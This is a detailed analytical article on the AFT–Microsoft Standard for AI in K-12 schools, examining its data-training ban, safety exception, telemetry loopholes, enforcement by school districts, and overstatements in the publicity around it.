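The AFT's claim is stronger if the AFT means rules that specifically address AI. Tennessee and Ohio have passed laws that require districts to adopt an AI policy, in Ohio's case by July 2026, but they leave much of the content to the districts. Other states have issued guidance, which can achieve little. Student Privacy Compass' *State Guidance on the Use of Generative AI in K-12 Education* explains that if a state merely advises schools to protect students' personal information when they use AI, each school still has to work out how, write a policy, train its staff and students, and enforce it. States have gone further in regulating companion chatbots, which are designed to simulate friendship. Since January 2026, California has required their operators to take precautions with users they know to be minors, and it allows people harmed by a violation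 to sue.

Members of Congress have introduced many bills. COPPA 2.0, reintroduced in 2025, proposed extending the children's privacy law to everyone under 17. The GUARD Act, from October 2025, proposed banning companion chatbots for minors, going further than the under-16 ban Weingarten has called for. House Republicans introduced their two privacy bills in April 2026. In September, Common Dreams' *AFT and Microsoft Reach 'First-of-Its-Kind' Deal to Protect Kids* still presented the Standard as something the unions had done while Congress failed to act.

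Federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI have so far left state student privacy laws in force. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from the budget bill a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Weingarten had complained about. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Under the order, officials must not propose overriding state laws on child safety or on how state governments buy and use AI. A law about what pupils type into a chatbot bought by a public school would seem to fall under both exceptions.

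Trump himself is less accommodating. Two weeks before the op-ed, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He is therefore unlikely to push for a new federal law on AI in classrooms. But his administration has threatened schools' funding under a 1974 privacy law, so it seems to object more to new duties for AI companies than to federal pressure on schools.

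### Real gaps and overstated ones

The union overstates the gaps in these areas:

- Selling student data and targeted advertising. FERPA's limits on contractors already rule out both for student records, and New York and California prohibit them directly.
- Parents' access to AI profiles. FERPA very probably covers a profile that a company keeps for a school, although few parents would know to ask for one.
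- State law. "No meaningful rules" is wrong for privacy in New York and California, and in the many states with similar statutes.

These gaps are real:

- Training. No federal law clearly stops a company from training its own model on the chats of pupils whose school has agreed to the product, and state laws differ.
- De-identified chats. Companies may use them freely under FERPA, and nobody routinely checks whether they have removed enough.
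- Penalties. FERPA threatens the school with a sanction that the government hardly ever carries out, and barely touches the company.
- Teenagers on personal accounts. COPPA no longer protects them, and FERPA generally does not apply because the company is not acting for their school.
- Anything beyond data. Neither FERPA nor COPPA requires an AI tutor to be accurate, or a human to review its judgment of a pupil.

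## What does the agreement between the union and Microsoft require?

The National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard bars companies from training their own AI on pupils' school chats, which no federal law clearly does. It applies to companies that sign it and districts that adopt its terms. It has ten principles and some general legal terms, followed by four addenda that set technical minimums, provide a checklist and record special arrangements for Microsoft.

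Principles 1, 2, 3 and 10 limit what data a company may collect, how it may use that data and how long it may keep it. Principles 4 and 8 cover how the AI behaves, including whether it works equally well for all pupils. Principle 6 covers security, Principle 7 covers information for families, and Principle 9 covers new features and changing suppliers. Principle 5 sets out how to enforce the rest. All ten apply only to educational products, not to general-purpose software that a school also uses.

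### The ban on training

Principle 1 of the Standard bars a company from using covered data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". Benchmarking measures a model against a set of test questions without changing it. Microsoft therefore can't even run last year's pupil essays through a new version of its tutor to see whether the feedback has improved.

The ban still applies after the company has removed names and other identifying details. FERPA stops restricting data at that point, so this is probably the Standard's most valuable addition to federal law. A company could also try to get around the ban by having a model write imitations of real essays and then training the next model on the imitations. The Standard therefore allows a company to train on artificial data only if it made the data without using anything from pupils, teachers or schools.

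The ban also covers chats that the company collected before it signed, but the clause does not require the company to undo training it has already done. The ban binds the company's subsidiaries and contractors, and it continues after the contract ends. It does not cover another company's model if the district itself connected that model to Microsoft's software.

### The safety exception

A company may still use covered data to protect users and to keep its product secure. The Standard names self-harm, grooming, child sexual abuse material, threats of violence, bullying and unauthorized access among the dangers that qualify. Without some exception of this kind, a company would struggle to improve the software that checks pupils' messages for signs of danger. The conditions are strict:

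- The company may use the data only for the safety purpose, and not for personalization, profiling, advertising or the general improvement of its models.
- It must use as little data as it reasonably can.
- It must delete or de-identify the data once safety and the law no longer require it.
- It must keep records that an auditor can check.
- If anyone questions a use, the company has to prove that it qualifies.

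These conditions are easiest to apply when the safety software is separate from the tutor. For example, Microsoft could use real messages to train a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories such as "possible self-harm" and "no concern", without changing the tutor. But a company may also build its safety functions into a larger model. The contract forbids using covered data to improve a generative model "except to the limited extent" that the company is working on a specific safeguard. Read literally, this exception would let a company train the tutor itself on real pupils' messages about self-harm so that it replied more safely to such messages.

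That reading might be rejected in a dispute, because the contract requires the exception to be interpreted narrowly. A senior officer must also confirm each year, if the Academy asks, that nothing derived from covered data has moved from safety systems into any other model or product. A company that had retrained its tutor on such messages could sign that statement only by counting the tutor as a safety system. Still, the wording should have been clearer, because these are among the most sensitive messages a school product will receive.

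### What telemetry leaves open

Principle 3 bars a company from using covered data for product development or research, but the Standard lets it use telemetry, which is not covered data, "to make product improvements". How much Microsoft can learn from classrooms therefore depends on which data counts as telemetry rather than covered data.

Some information is hard to classify. Product designers would like to know how often pupils ask for a second answer, or which exercise most of them give up on. After removing any link to individual pupils, the company could plausibly call those figures operational data and use them to redesign the product.

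Principle 1 bars the use of covered data to train any AI model, whereas the definition of telemetry rules out only "generative-model training". A company could apparently use telemetry to train another kind of model, such as one that predicts when its servers will be busy. It could not use telemetry to draw inferences about pupils' behavior or tailor the AI's answers to an individual pupil.

Sparks points out that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. In her example, one teacher uploads reading exercises for a group that includes pupils with a type of dyslexia. A pupil uploads an essay about a family fight on vacation in Maine, and the writing shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher asks the AI for a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. Someone with access to all three documents might be able to identify the child. According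 to Sparks, studies have shown AI models re-identifying people in this way, although none has used student data.

The example is a good argument for the Standard's ban on training on de-identified text. It is less relevant to telemetry, the technical data about how a product runs, because teachers and pupils typed or uploaded all three documents. Counts and timings reveal far less than essays, but they could still point to someone in a very small school, especially since the company may keep telemetry linked to a particular district for certain purposes. The company also makes the initial judgment about whether it has removed enough identifying information.

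### Collecting, keeping and deleting data

Principle 2 of the Standard lets a company collect only the data it strictly needs to deliver the product the district has bought. That can include a pupil's class, teacher or rough location if the product depends on them. Before it introduces a feature likely to increase risks to pupils, the company must complete a privacy impact assessment, a study of how the feature could affect people's privacy. The company follows its own standard practices for the assessment and shares the relevant documents on request if the recipient keeps them confidential.

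The same principle lists practices that the company may not engage in unless the district approves them in writing. They include tracking precise location, logging keystrokes, continuously monitoring attention, building long-term profiles, and collecting biometric data such as face recognition, voice prints or eye movements. Fairplay, which criticized the deal on other grounds, credited it with "strong data minimization requirements", which fairly describes the default. But the list also includes collecting more data than the immediate session, administration or oversight requires, so a district's approval can loosen part of the necessity rule too.

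Under Principle 3, covered data belongs to the district and its students. The company cannot sell or license the data, and it can share the data only to provide the service, obey the law or "ensure the safety of minors". It must let the district export the data in ordinary file formats and must store it in North America or the European Union. The district can find out which region holds its data, but the Standard does not give it the right to insist on storage in the United States.

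The company has up to 180 days to delete data from its active systems after the district tells it to. It also has up to 180 days to delete backup copies, but the contract doesn't make clear whether that period starts at the same time or after the first one ends. Principle 10 refers to a maximum retention period set in Principle 3, but Principle 3 only sets the deadlines that follow a deletion request. If a district hasn't ordered a deletion or chosen a retention period, the only limit is the general rule that companies may not keep covered data longer than the service requires.

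The Academy was more careful with its own account, where it intends to have prompts and answers deleted at the end of every session unless it expressly chooses to keep them longer for an educational purpose. A district could use the same setting.

Pupils have separate rights over memory files, the notes a tool saves between sessions. A pupil must be able to read, in plain language, what the tool has saved about her, erase it, and use the tool with memory off. For younger children, a parent can exercise these rights through the district. The company may use the notes about a pupil only to serve that pupil.

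The rules on memory are somewhat loosely drafted. Under Principle 2, the district "must disable" memory features that its retention and deletion settings, or equivalent controls, do not govern. But Principle 5 states that nothing in the Standard imposes any obligation on the district, so a district that leaves such a feature on has probably not broken its contract.

### How the AI has to behave

Principle 4 of the Standard prohibits AI systems from making decisions for teachers and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". Allowing for review is weaker than requiring it, so a tool that proposes reading groups would seem to comply if the teacher can change the groups, even if she never reviews them.

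The contract also lists five ways of using AI that it forbids without exception:

- grading work when no person checks the grades;
- deciding on or recommending discipline after analyzing how a student or teacher behaves;
- choosing pupils' courses or ability groups automatically, or referring them to special education that way;
- assessing anyone's emotions or psychology;
- watching people in order to predict what they will do.

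The sentence above the list commits the Academy to teach educators not to use AI in these ways. It does not commit Microsoft to withhold software that does these things. Microsoft can sell a product that grades essays automatically, provided a teacher can review the grades. A teacher in a district that adopts the Standard may never attend the Academy's training. A separate form for the Academy's own account with Microsoft prohibits unreviewed grading, but it binds only the Academy and Microsoft.

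The ban on companion features applies to Microsoft itself, which may not provide features designed to simulate friendship, foster emotional dependency, encourage users to disclose sensitive information, or keep pupils engaged "for longer than the learning task requires". The last restriction could cover daily streaks, if Microsoft added them to keep children in the app. The ban covers users of all ages, whereas Weingarten had called for a ban on companion chatbots for under-16s.

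Whether a feature breaches the agreement depends on what the company designed it to do. Millions of students turn to chatbots for emotional support and personal advice as well as schoolwork, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A lonely pupil can become attached to an ordinary homework tutor, but that alone would not put the tutor's maker in breach.

Some AI tools can also act on a user's behalf, for example by sending a message, handing in work or buying something. A district must be able to switch off all such abilities for students. Those with consequences outside the company's own systems must be off by default, and only an authorized administrator can turn them on. That rule would cover a tool that emails a college admissions office for a student, but it may not cover one that hands in homework through Microsoft's Teams software, since that action stays inside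 Microsoft's systems. A later sentence requires the district's explicit approval for "any such capability", which could mean every kind of action or only those with outside consequences.

The remaining rules in Principle 4 are more modest. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with AI, warn them that answers may be wrong, and publish a summary of the data behind their models. They may not deliberately build a system to produce material they know is false, but an ordinary mistake by the AI is not a breach if they have reasonable safeguards and correct serious problems. They must also evaluate their safeguards for subjects such as suicide, sexual content and abuse, including their crisis protocols.

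### Does it work equally well for everyone?

Principles 4 and 8 of the Standard require a company to test its tools on different groups of students. If a tool performs materially worse for students of color, students with disabilities or English learners, the company may release it only if it discloses the problem and presents a plan to fix it. The Standard also requires accessibility features such as captions, dictation and screen reader support, and it prohibits students from buying better features than classmates on the same subscription have.

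Within 12 months, Microsoft must also fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how well AI products in schools serve different groups. The Academy or an independent academic institution will choose the researchers, who will control the methods and publication. Microsoft's data scientists can advise them, but the company cannot edit, delay or suppress the findings. These terms are unusually good for company-funded research. It is unclear whether the deadline applies to funding the study or finishing it, and peer review alone can take many months.

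The privacy rules make this study harder. Suppose the researchers want to know whether a writing tutor gives worse advice to children who are learning English. The most direct way would be to compare the advice it has already given to thousands of them with the advice it gave other pupils. But the company may not use covered data for benchmarking, and the Standard does not authorize it to infer which pupils belong to which group. Researchers can instead use public datasets, artificial essays, aggregate findings that protect privacy, or properly authorized studies. That seems a sensible compromise, but artificial essays may not include the mistakes that the tutor handles badly in a real classroom.

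### Security, notice and leaving

Principle 6 and Addendum B of the Standard set the technical minimums. A company must encrypt stored covered data with AES-256 or an equivalent. It must encrypt data it sends or receives with version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. Employees need more than a password to reach systems that hold the data, and the company must end their access within 24 hours of their leaving. Outside specialists must try to break into the systems once a year. The company then has 30 days to fix serious weaknesses and 90 days to fix moderate ones.

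Large cloud companies probably do most of this already. One weakness is that the company only has to keep its record of who looked at pupils' data for 180 days. A district that suspected an employee of reading a child's chats a year earlier might find that the record no longer exists.

Principle 9 bars a company from activating a feature with new data practices or new powers to act without giving notice and letting administrators manage it. A feature can therefore arrive switched on in a district where nobody read the notice, even though the principle opens by stating that educators, not vendors, decide how educational products evolve. The Academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", but none of the ten principles sets such a period for new features. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft. A district that wants to leave can export its data free of charge, and has at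 least 30 days to do so after the Standard's terms end.

The agreement gives parents information but little power to refuse. Principle 7 has "meaningful consent" in its title but doesn't require anyone's consent. It requires plain-language materials, which Microsoft published in December, and a way for families to ask questions. Principle 2 mentions parental consent, but only for children under 13 where the law already requires it.

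### From a pupil's message to its deletion

Suppose the twelve-year-old writing the essay about her grandmother's cancer adds a line saying she has been hurting herself since the diagnosis, and asks the tool to improve the paragraph. Her district has adopted the Standard, and the tool is an educational product.

Principle 2 requires the district to get parental consent, if the law calls for it, before a student can type anything. When she starts, Principle 4 requires a notice that she is using AI. The paragraph she writes is student data under the definitions, which makes it covered data, so Addendum B requires it to be encrypted on its way to Microsoft.

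Microsoft's software may then scan the paragraph for signs of danger. The safety exception in Principle 1 permits this, and Principle 4 allows safety functions to be on by default. Microsoft mostly decides how the tool replies, because Principle 4 requires the company to evaluate its crisis protocols but doesn't specify what they should contain. The tool might stop editing and urge her to talk to an adult she trusts. If it asks a gentle question to find out how serious the danger is, Microsoft comes closer to violating the companion clause, which forbids features designed to encourage the disclosure of sensitive information. The company would have a strong defense, since the question is meant to protect her, but the clause has no exception for emergencies.

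No clause requires Microsoft to tell anyone at her school. Principle 3 allows it to share data for a child's safety, and Principle 4 prevents a safety function from taking outside action on its own unless a person reviews the action or the district has approved the controls. That limit is reasonable because software can mistake an essay about a character in a novel for a confession, and an automatic call to the police could do real harm. But a district that has never set up alerts to a counselor may find that no alert goes out. A district should ask Microsoft about this more urgently than about anything else in the example.

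If memory is on, the tool might save a note that she has been hurting herself. Under Principle 3, she can read and delete the note, and her parents can do the same through the district. Under Principle 1, Microsoft may not use her paragraph to improve how the tutor teaches writing, but it may use it to improve the software that detects self-harm, within the conditions of the safety exception.

Suppose she wrote the message on February 1, 2027, and the district orders its deletion on March 1. Under Principle 3, Microsoft has until August 28 to remove it from active systems. If the limit for backups runs from the same day, Microsoft must delete the backup copies by August 28 too. If it starts only when the first period ends, a copy could exist until February 24, 2028, by which time she would probably be 13. Microsoft may keep anything it still needs for safety or legal reasons beyond those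 dates. After that, it can de-identify the message instead of deleting it, although the ban on general training would still apply. The agreement doesn't require Microsoft to retrain safety software that was already trained on her message.

### Where the publicity goes further than the text

Principle 2 of the agreement lets a district approve tracking in writing, although the AFT's September 9 press release said that "students can never be tracked" and Gioino wrote in Fortune that companies "cannot track students". With that approval, a company could log a child's keystrokes or follow her location, and the clause does not require anyone to ask her parents. The rule does stop a company from starting to track students on its own by changing its terms, and parents can demand to see the written approval. It gives them much less protection from a district that wants to monitor its pupils.

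Microsoft's fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard describes the rule accurately, stating that tracking, profiling and biometrics "require limits and review". But Microsoft also posted the joint AFT press release on its own news site, so both the company and the union promoted the stronger version of the rule.

Addendum C exempts two Microsoft products that help students practice public speaking, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, from all of Principle 2's prohibitions, without requiring a district's approval. Microsoft had a clear reason to ask for this, since Microsoft (2023) advertised that Speaker Coach could analyze "physical mannerisms, posture, and eye contact", which comes close to the eye tracking on the prohibited list. With Speaker Progress, a teacher assigns a talk of up to ten minutes and the student records it on camera. According to Microsoft's *Getting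 started with Speaker Progress for educators*, AI then evaluates the student's body language, pace, pitch and use of words such as "um".

Some exemption was reasonable, because a speaking coach is of little use if it cannot watch or listen to the speaker. This one is broader than it had to be, since it also lifts the prohibitions on location tracking and long-term profiling. Addendum C justifies it by describing the products as working during a "user-initiated" activity and not for monitoring or profiling. That description fits Speaker Coach, which a pupil can open for a private rehearsal, better than Speaker Progress, where the teacher sets the task. According to Microsoft's *Promote independent practice with Speaker Coach*, Speaker Progress also automatically sends practice data to Education Insights, the company's dashboard for teachers, while data from rehearsals with Speaker Coach in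 PowerPoint is not included. A record of how a child performs over a year could help her teacher, but it is also a kind of profile. The ban on training still covers the recordings.

The claims about decisions are closer to the text. The AFT wrote that AI "cannot make decisions without human oversight", and "oversight" is vague enough to include a system that merely allows for review. Gioino overstates the requirement by saying that a human must review the decisions.

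Microsoft's fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard overstates the limits on using data for product development. It tells schools that companies cannot use their data this way, which is correct for covered data, but it does not mention that telemetry may be used to improve products. In ABC News, the claim appeared as a promise about "the data it collects", which would include telemetry.

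The agreement requires companies to warn customers of data breaches even after a contract ends, but its two limits on how long this duty lasts conflict. Under Principle 10, it lasts two years or until the company no longer holds the data, whichever comes first. Under Principle 9, it lasts as long as the company or one of its contractors has the data. Sparks overstated the duty by describing it as permanent.

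Smith has described these protections as covering more districts than the contract requires. Gioino reports him saying that they would take effect on November 1 for every district Microsoft works with, even if the district did nothing to adopt them. Microsoft is free to do that, but the ten principles bind it only for a customer "who has opted in".

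## Can a school district hold Microsoft to the agreement?

A school district can enforce the Standard's protections against Microsoft once they are in its own contract with the company. Until then, it has only Microsoft's public promises. Even if a district adds the terms, they may not cover the AI tool its pupils use most, or the rest of the contract may limit how much money the district can recover.

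### How the terms get into a district's contract

Smith and Weingarten signed a contract between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction. School districts are not parties to it, and non-parties usually cannot sue over a contract. The Academy's Standard therefore requires Microsoft to offer the same protections to any US school customer that asks. Once Microsoft and a district add those protections to the district's own agreement, the district can enforce them without help from the Academy or the union.

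A district can ask Microsoft at any time to add the terms to its contract, and Microsoft then has to "work diligently" to do so. The district doesn't have to renegotiate the rest of the contract or buy anything else, according to THE Journal. Microsoft had until December 6 to make the terms available and did so on November 1.

In one version of his article, Keierleber calls the added terms a "rider". The rider doesn't have to repeat the Standard word for word, as long as it gives at least the same protection in substance. This makes the terms easier to fit into contracts that differ from state to state, but a district has to read its rider to check what it covers. If the rider left out the ban on benchmarking, the district would struggle to sue over benchmarking. The Academy could complain that Microsoft had offered less than it promised, but the district would still need a corrected rider.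 Attaching the full text of the ten principles would avoid the problem. The Standard also advises districts to specify which document prevails in a conflict, which is worth doing because Microsoft's ordinary product terms stay in force alongside the rider.

Smith's claim that every district would get the protections without having to act is hard to reconcile with this. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News also has Smith saying that the standards would apply to all schools with Microsoft contracts from November 1, so Gioino did not simply mishear him. But Gioino's own article says the Standard becomes legally enforceable "once written into a district's Microsoft agreement". Microsoft's fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard promises only to make the protections "available", and tells districts that they "can add them". K-12 Dive described the arrangement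 the same way. A month after the protections were supposed to start automatically, Spelhaug was still counting the districts interested in adding the terms, which would be pointless if every district already had them.

Smith's remark makes more sense as a description of how Microsoft intends to behave. The company runs much the same service for thousands of districts, and it would be awkward to train models only on chats from districts that had not sent a request. Pupils may therefore get much of the protection even if their district never sends one. But if Microsoft changed its practice, a district without the rider could not end its contract or claim damages for a breach of the Standard.

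Such a district would have to hope that a regulator steps in. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a public promise from a company's president could be evidence of deception. The student privacy lawyer Amelia Vance told Keierleber that Microsoft's standards are far from the first industry-led effort. Earlier promises also relied on the threat of FTC action. Under the Student Privacy Pledge, launched in 2014, education companies publicly promised not to sell student data, but the pledge gave schools no contractual rights. Microsoft's standards come with the option of a contract, which makes them stronger than a pledge for districts that use it.

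### Which Microsoft products fall outside

The rider protects pupils only when they use an educational product. The Standard defines this as a service or feature that uses generative AI, that Microsoft designed and marketed primarily for education, and that people sign in to under an agreement with a school body. The definition excludes general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing, software development and workplace assistance, even if a school has licensed them.

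That exclusion covers most of what Microsoft sells to schools. Word, PowerPoint and OneDrive are productivity products, Outlook and Teams are for communication and collaboration, Bing is a search engine, and Azure is a cloud service. Pupils may use several of them every day, but businesses use the same basic products. The exclusion doesn't cover Learning Zone, which Microsoft built for live lessons, at least where Learning Zone uses generative AI. Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress are presumably educational products too, since Microsoft would not otherwise have needed an exemption for them.

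It is harder to tell whether the Standard covers Copilot Chat, which matters more than the other programs because pupils are most likely to type something personal into it. Microsoft's *Empowering educators with AI innovation and insights* (2025) announced that Copilot Chat was generally available to teenage students. But it is also an office assistant, so on an ordinary reading it is a general-purpose product and the Standard doesn't apply to it. Its Study and Learn mode probably qualifies, because it was made for students and the definition covers "features" as well as whole services.

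A pupil could then move outside the agreement by asking the same question in the ordinary chat instead of Study and Learn. A district can prevent this with a setting that restricts students to Study and Learn. THE Journal reports that the setting also applies to Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Edge browser. Whether the privacy terms apply may therefore depend on this setting.

The agreement does nothing about teachers who paste pupils' work into ordinary Copilot Chat. On its page about Copilot Chat in districts such as Fulton County Schools, Microsoft advises customers to watch who can use the tool and "what files or prompts users provide". That advice matters more if Copilot Chat falls outside the Standard, because the district would then have to rely on its ordinary Microsoft terms and on privacy law.

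Copilot Notebooks raises a similar difficulty because Microsoft also offers it to businesses, so the company could argue that it did not design the product primarily for schools. The pitch that Sparks quotes from Microsoft, an "AI-powered workspace built around [students'] own materials", does sound educational.

The definition also leaves out AI that isn't generative. The Standard would not apply to an older kind of model that used attendance and grades only to score each pupil's risk of dropping out, even though such a program could affect pupils more than a chatbot does.

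The rider also doesn't cover software that a district buys from another company. Sparks includes data processed by "third-party vendors like Khanmigo or PowerSchool" in what Microsoft's agreement protects, but the text of the Standard supports this only for a company that handles the data on Microsoft's behalf. A district that buys an AI tutor directly from another supplier needs a promise from that supplier.

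The Standard doesn't list the Microsoft products it covers. The form for the Academy's own account has a space for each product's name and version, and a district would benefit from including the same details in its rider. Naming Copilot Chat there would settle in advance whether the Standard covers it, which could otherwise become an expensive dispute. Microsoft doesn't have to agree, but if it refused, the district would at least know that coverage wasn't assured.

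### What happens after a breach

Suppose a district has added the terms, and at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 8, 2027, Microsoft discovers that an employee of one of its contractors copied several thousand pupils' chats from a covered product in January.

Principle 5 of the Standard gives Microsoft 72 hours to tell the district, so the notice is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The 72 hours start when Microsoft learns of or reasonably suspects a breach, so the two months before that don't count. The first notice can be incomplete if it makes clear what the company is still investigating, and Microsoft must then send updates as it learns more.

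Microsoft is responsible for its contractor's conduct, so it cannot tell the district to sue the contractor instead. The district can end its agreement if the breach is "material", meaning serious, and Microsoft has not cured it. The two sides might disagree about what counts as a cure. Microsoft could argue that removing the contractor and closing the gap in its security cured the breach, while the district could answer that somebody still has the chats. The Standard doesn't settle this, and the district's own contract determines how long Microsoft has to cure the breach.

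When the Academy makes a complaint, Microsoft has whatever time is "reasonable under the circumstances" to fix the problem, considering the risk, the problem's complexity and the work involved, with no maximum. The fixed deadlines of 30 and 90 days apply only to weaknesses found in security tests, though Gioino writes more generally that Microsoft must fix security issues by a set deadline.

Under the agreement, the district can also "seek damages from bad actors", as Mulgrew said in the AFT's September press release. The Standard sets no fine or fixed payment, so the district would have to pursue damages through the remedies in its own agreement and in law. Software contracts commonly cap what the supplier has to pay, often at some multiple of what the customer has paid, and the Standard doesn't expressly remove such a cap. If an AI tool comes free with a subscription, a cap based on the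 tool's price could be very low.

The district would also have to show what the breach cost it. It could probably count staff time, letters to families and lawyers' fees for dealing with the leak. The worst harm would fall on the pupils, whose embarrassment or distress is not the district's loss. If their parents sued the district, the Standard would not require Microsoft to defend it. Microsoft did promise to defend the Academy and the AFT, and to pay any damages, if a school customer or its users sue them over one of the covered products.

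An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, would often be more useful than money. The district, the Academy and the AFT can each ask for one without first going through the talks and the time allowed for repairs, if it is reasonably necessary to prevent or limit continuing harm.

This matters most for training, because money cannot undo it. If Microsoft started training an AI tutor on pupils' essays, a judge could stop the training before the company released the tutor. The Standard doesn't specify what should happen to a model already trained on the essays. A district could ask the court to order Microsoft to destroy the model, as the Federal Trade Commission required of the former Weight Watchers, but it would have to persuade the judge that the contract or the law allowed such an order.

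Either the Academy or the AFT can also expel Microsoft from the Standard, which districts cannot do. The breach must be material or repeated, and Microsoft must have failed to fix it after discussing it with them and having time to do so. They cannot expel Microsoft just because the fix is unfinished if the company is working on it diligently. If the two sides disagree, their senior representatives must meet before either body can expel the company.

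Microsoft would then have to stop advertising that it meets the Standard and post a notice of its removal on its public trust page. The union could announce the expulsion, but would normally have to show Microsoft the statement five business days earlier and could not present a disputed accusation as proven. Districts' riders would stay in force, so expulsion would not directly change what Microsoft owed any school. It would hurt Microsoft's reputation, and the company could lose sales if districts had begun to ask for the Standard when they buy AI.

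### Finding out and proving it

All of these remedies depend on someone noticing the violation. The 72-hour rule applies to unauthorized access, disclosure, alteration or destruction of data. If Microsoft's managers told its engineers to use pupils' chats for training, that would violate Principle 1, but the company could argue that it was not a "breach" that had to be reported within 72 hours.

For that situation the Standard relies on the senior officer's annual statement, which must also confirm that nobody used covered data for forbidden training. The statement is worth having because an officer who signed a false one would take a serious personal risk. But Microsoft owes it only to the Academy, so a district that wants its own statement should ask for one in the rider.

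Smith told Gioino that the best medicine for any company is "sunshine transparency", and the AFT emphasized third-party audits. Most of the auditing consists of certifications, for which outside assessors check a company's systems against general criteria:

- SOC 2 Type II covers how well security and related controls worked over a period of time. Microsoft renewed its report for Microsoft 365 in September 2025 and had a "bridge letter", a company's own assurance for the gap between audits, through August 2026.
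- ISO 27001 covers information security and ISO 27701 covers privacy management. Microsoft 365 has both until July 28, 2027.
- ISO 42001 covers how a company manages AI. Microsoft had not completed the assessment for its educational products when it signed, and aims to do so by December 31, 2027.
- FedRAMP Moderate is a federal security authorization for cloud services. It is "not available for Microsoft Education Products", and the Standard requires it only where a particular customer or use does.

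The bridge letter expired a week before the two presidents signed, probably just a matter of timing, since the next annual report would have been due that month. The missing AI certificate is a bigger gap because it is the only one of these documents that deals specifically with AI, and Microsoft may not have it until almost 16 months into a two-year agreement. The delay doesn't violate the Standard, which lets a company sign while still working toward a certificate if it gives a target date.

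Even a full set of certificates would not show that Microsoft had kept all ten promises. An assessor can confirm that the company controls access to its databases without checking whether an authorized team ran last year's essays through a new AI tutor. The records Microsoft must keep under the safety exception allow a more direct check, but they cover only uses that Microsoft has classed as safety work. The Academy can get the full audit reports on request, while districts can read summaries on the trust page, which Microsoft must update every three months.

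Microsoft's description of itself as a processor could also complicate a lawsuit. If a district complained that a tool had kept pupils' chats too long, Microsoft might reply that the district had instructed it to, by choosing that setting or leaving the default in place. The logs would be the best evidence, but Microsoft holds them and has to keep them for only 180 days. In the example of the copied chats, Microsoft could start deleting the January records in July, so the district should ask it in writing to preserve them as soon as the notice arrives.

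Under European data protection law and several US state privacy laws, though, a company is a controller for any use of data it decides on itself, even if its contract calls it a processor. A district could make a similar argument. Microsoft is plainly working for the school when it stores a pupil's essay so that she can finish it tomorrow, but using data about how pupils work to redesign a product looks more like a decision it made for its own benefit. The Standard allows that use of telemetry on the basis that the data no longer identifies anyone. If Microsoft had not removed enough identifying information, it would struggle to blame the district's instructions.

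### Promises that districts and parents cannot enforce

On the day Microsoft published its guide for families, Spelhaug wrote that the company's promises were "commitments schools can hold us to", as THE Journal reported. Schools can hold Microsoft to the terms in a rider, but not to the guide. Under Principle 7, the guide is general information, not a warranty, and neither districts nor parents may rely on or enforce that principle. If the guide wrongly said that a feature was off by default, the Academy could use the complaint procedure. A parent could not sue Microsoft under the Standard for misleading her, though she might have a claim under consumer protection law.

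Microsoft also owes the Academy alone its duty to pay for the independent study of how well AI products serve different groups of pupils. If the company never paid for the study, a district whose English learners were getting poor advice from an AI tutor could not demand it. The district could still insist that Microsoft disclose known weaknesses and present a plan to fix them, because Principle 8 separately requires this.

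The rest of the Standard doesn't expressly bar parents from enforcing the agreement, but it doesn't give them a right to sue either. In some states, a parent could try arguing that she can enforce the agreement because Microsoft and the district made it for her child's benefit. Courts are often reluctant to accept this argument for contracts with public bodies, because almost everything a school district buys is meant to benefit students.

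Josh Golin of Fairplay objects to enforcing children's privacy this way. He told Common Dreams that the agreement "places an unfair burden on schools", and that Congress and the states should have passed standards that attorneys general and private citizens could enforce. He has a point about the burden. Every district has to request the terms, check the rider, watch for violations and pay for any lawsuit, and many have no lawyer on staff. A state attorney general could bring one case for all the state's pupils.

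Weingarten and Smith have not really disputed this. Weingarten's defense, in Sparks's account, was that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list". That is a good argument for a contract over a voluntary pledge, but it doesn't answer Golin, who wants more enforcement than a contract can give. Their better answer is that Congress has passed no such law and districts need something in the meantime. The Academy can also seek an injunction without waiting for a district to go to court, which eases the burden on districts a little.

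### If Microsoft leaves

The ten principles last for two years from signing, so they expire in September 2028 unless Microsoft and the Academy both renew them in writing. Microsoft can leave earlier, without giving a reason, on 60 days' notice. If it had given notice on the day the op-ed appeared, it could have left by February 1, 2027.

A district's rider should still apply if Microsoft leaves the agreement, because the rider belongs to a separate contract. The Standard confirms this for a company that the Academy expels, but has no equivalent provision for one that leaves by choice or lets the agreement expire. A badly worded rider could create doubt, for instance by promising to follow the Standard "as in force from time to time". Copying the protections into the rider and giving them their own end date would be safer. Even then, Microsoft could offer different terms when the district's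 subscription came up for renewal.

Some duties continue after the Standard's terms have ended:

- Microsoft may never use the covered data for training, or sell or share it.
- It must delete the data when the district tells it to, for at least two years and for as long as it still holds any.
- It must let the district export its data free of charge for at least 30 days before deleting it.
- It must report data breaches, though Principles 9 and 10 disagree about how long.

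The disagreement could matter if, for example, a district's terms ended on June 30, 2027, but Microsoft kept some pupils' messages for a safety investigation and hackers stole them in 2030. Principle 9 would require Microsoft to tell the district because it still had the data, but under Principle 10 that duty would have ended on June 30, 2029. The district could point to the Standard's guiding principle, "When in doubt, protect the students, families, and educators", and would have a good chance of winning. State data breach laws might not help, because many of them mainly cover details such as Social Security and bank account numbers, which the stolen messages may not contain. Adding one sentence to the rider would make clear whether Microsoft still had to tell the district.

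These lasting duties mainly protect what pupils typed while the terms applied. If the district kept using Microsoft's tools under a new contract without the rider, it would have a much weaker case for applying those duties to the next year's chats.

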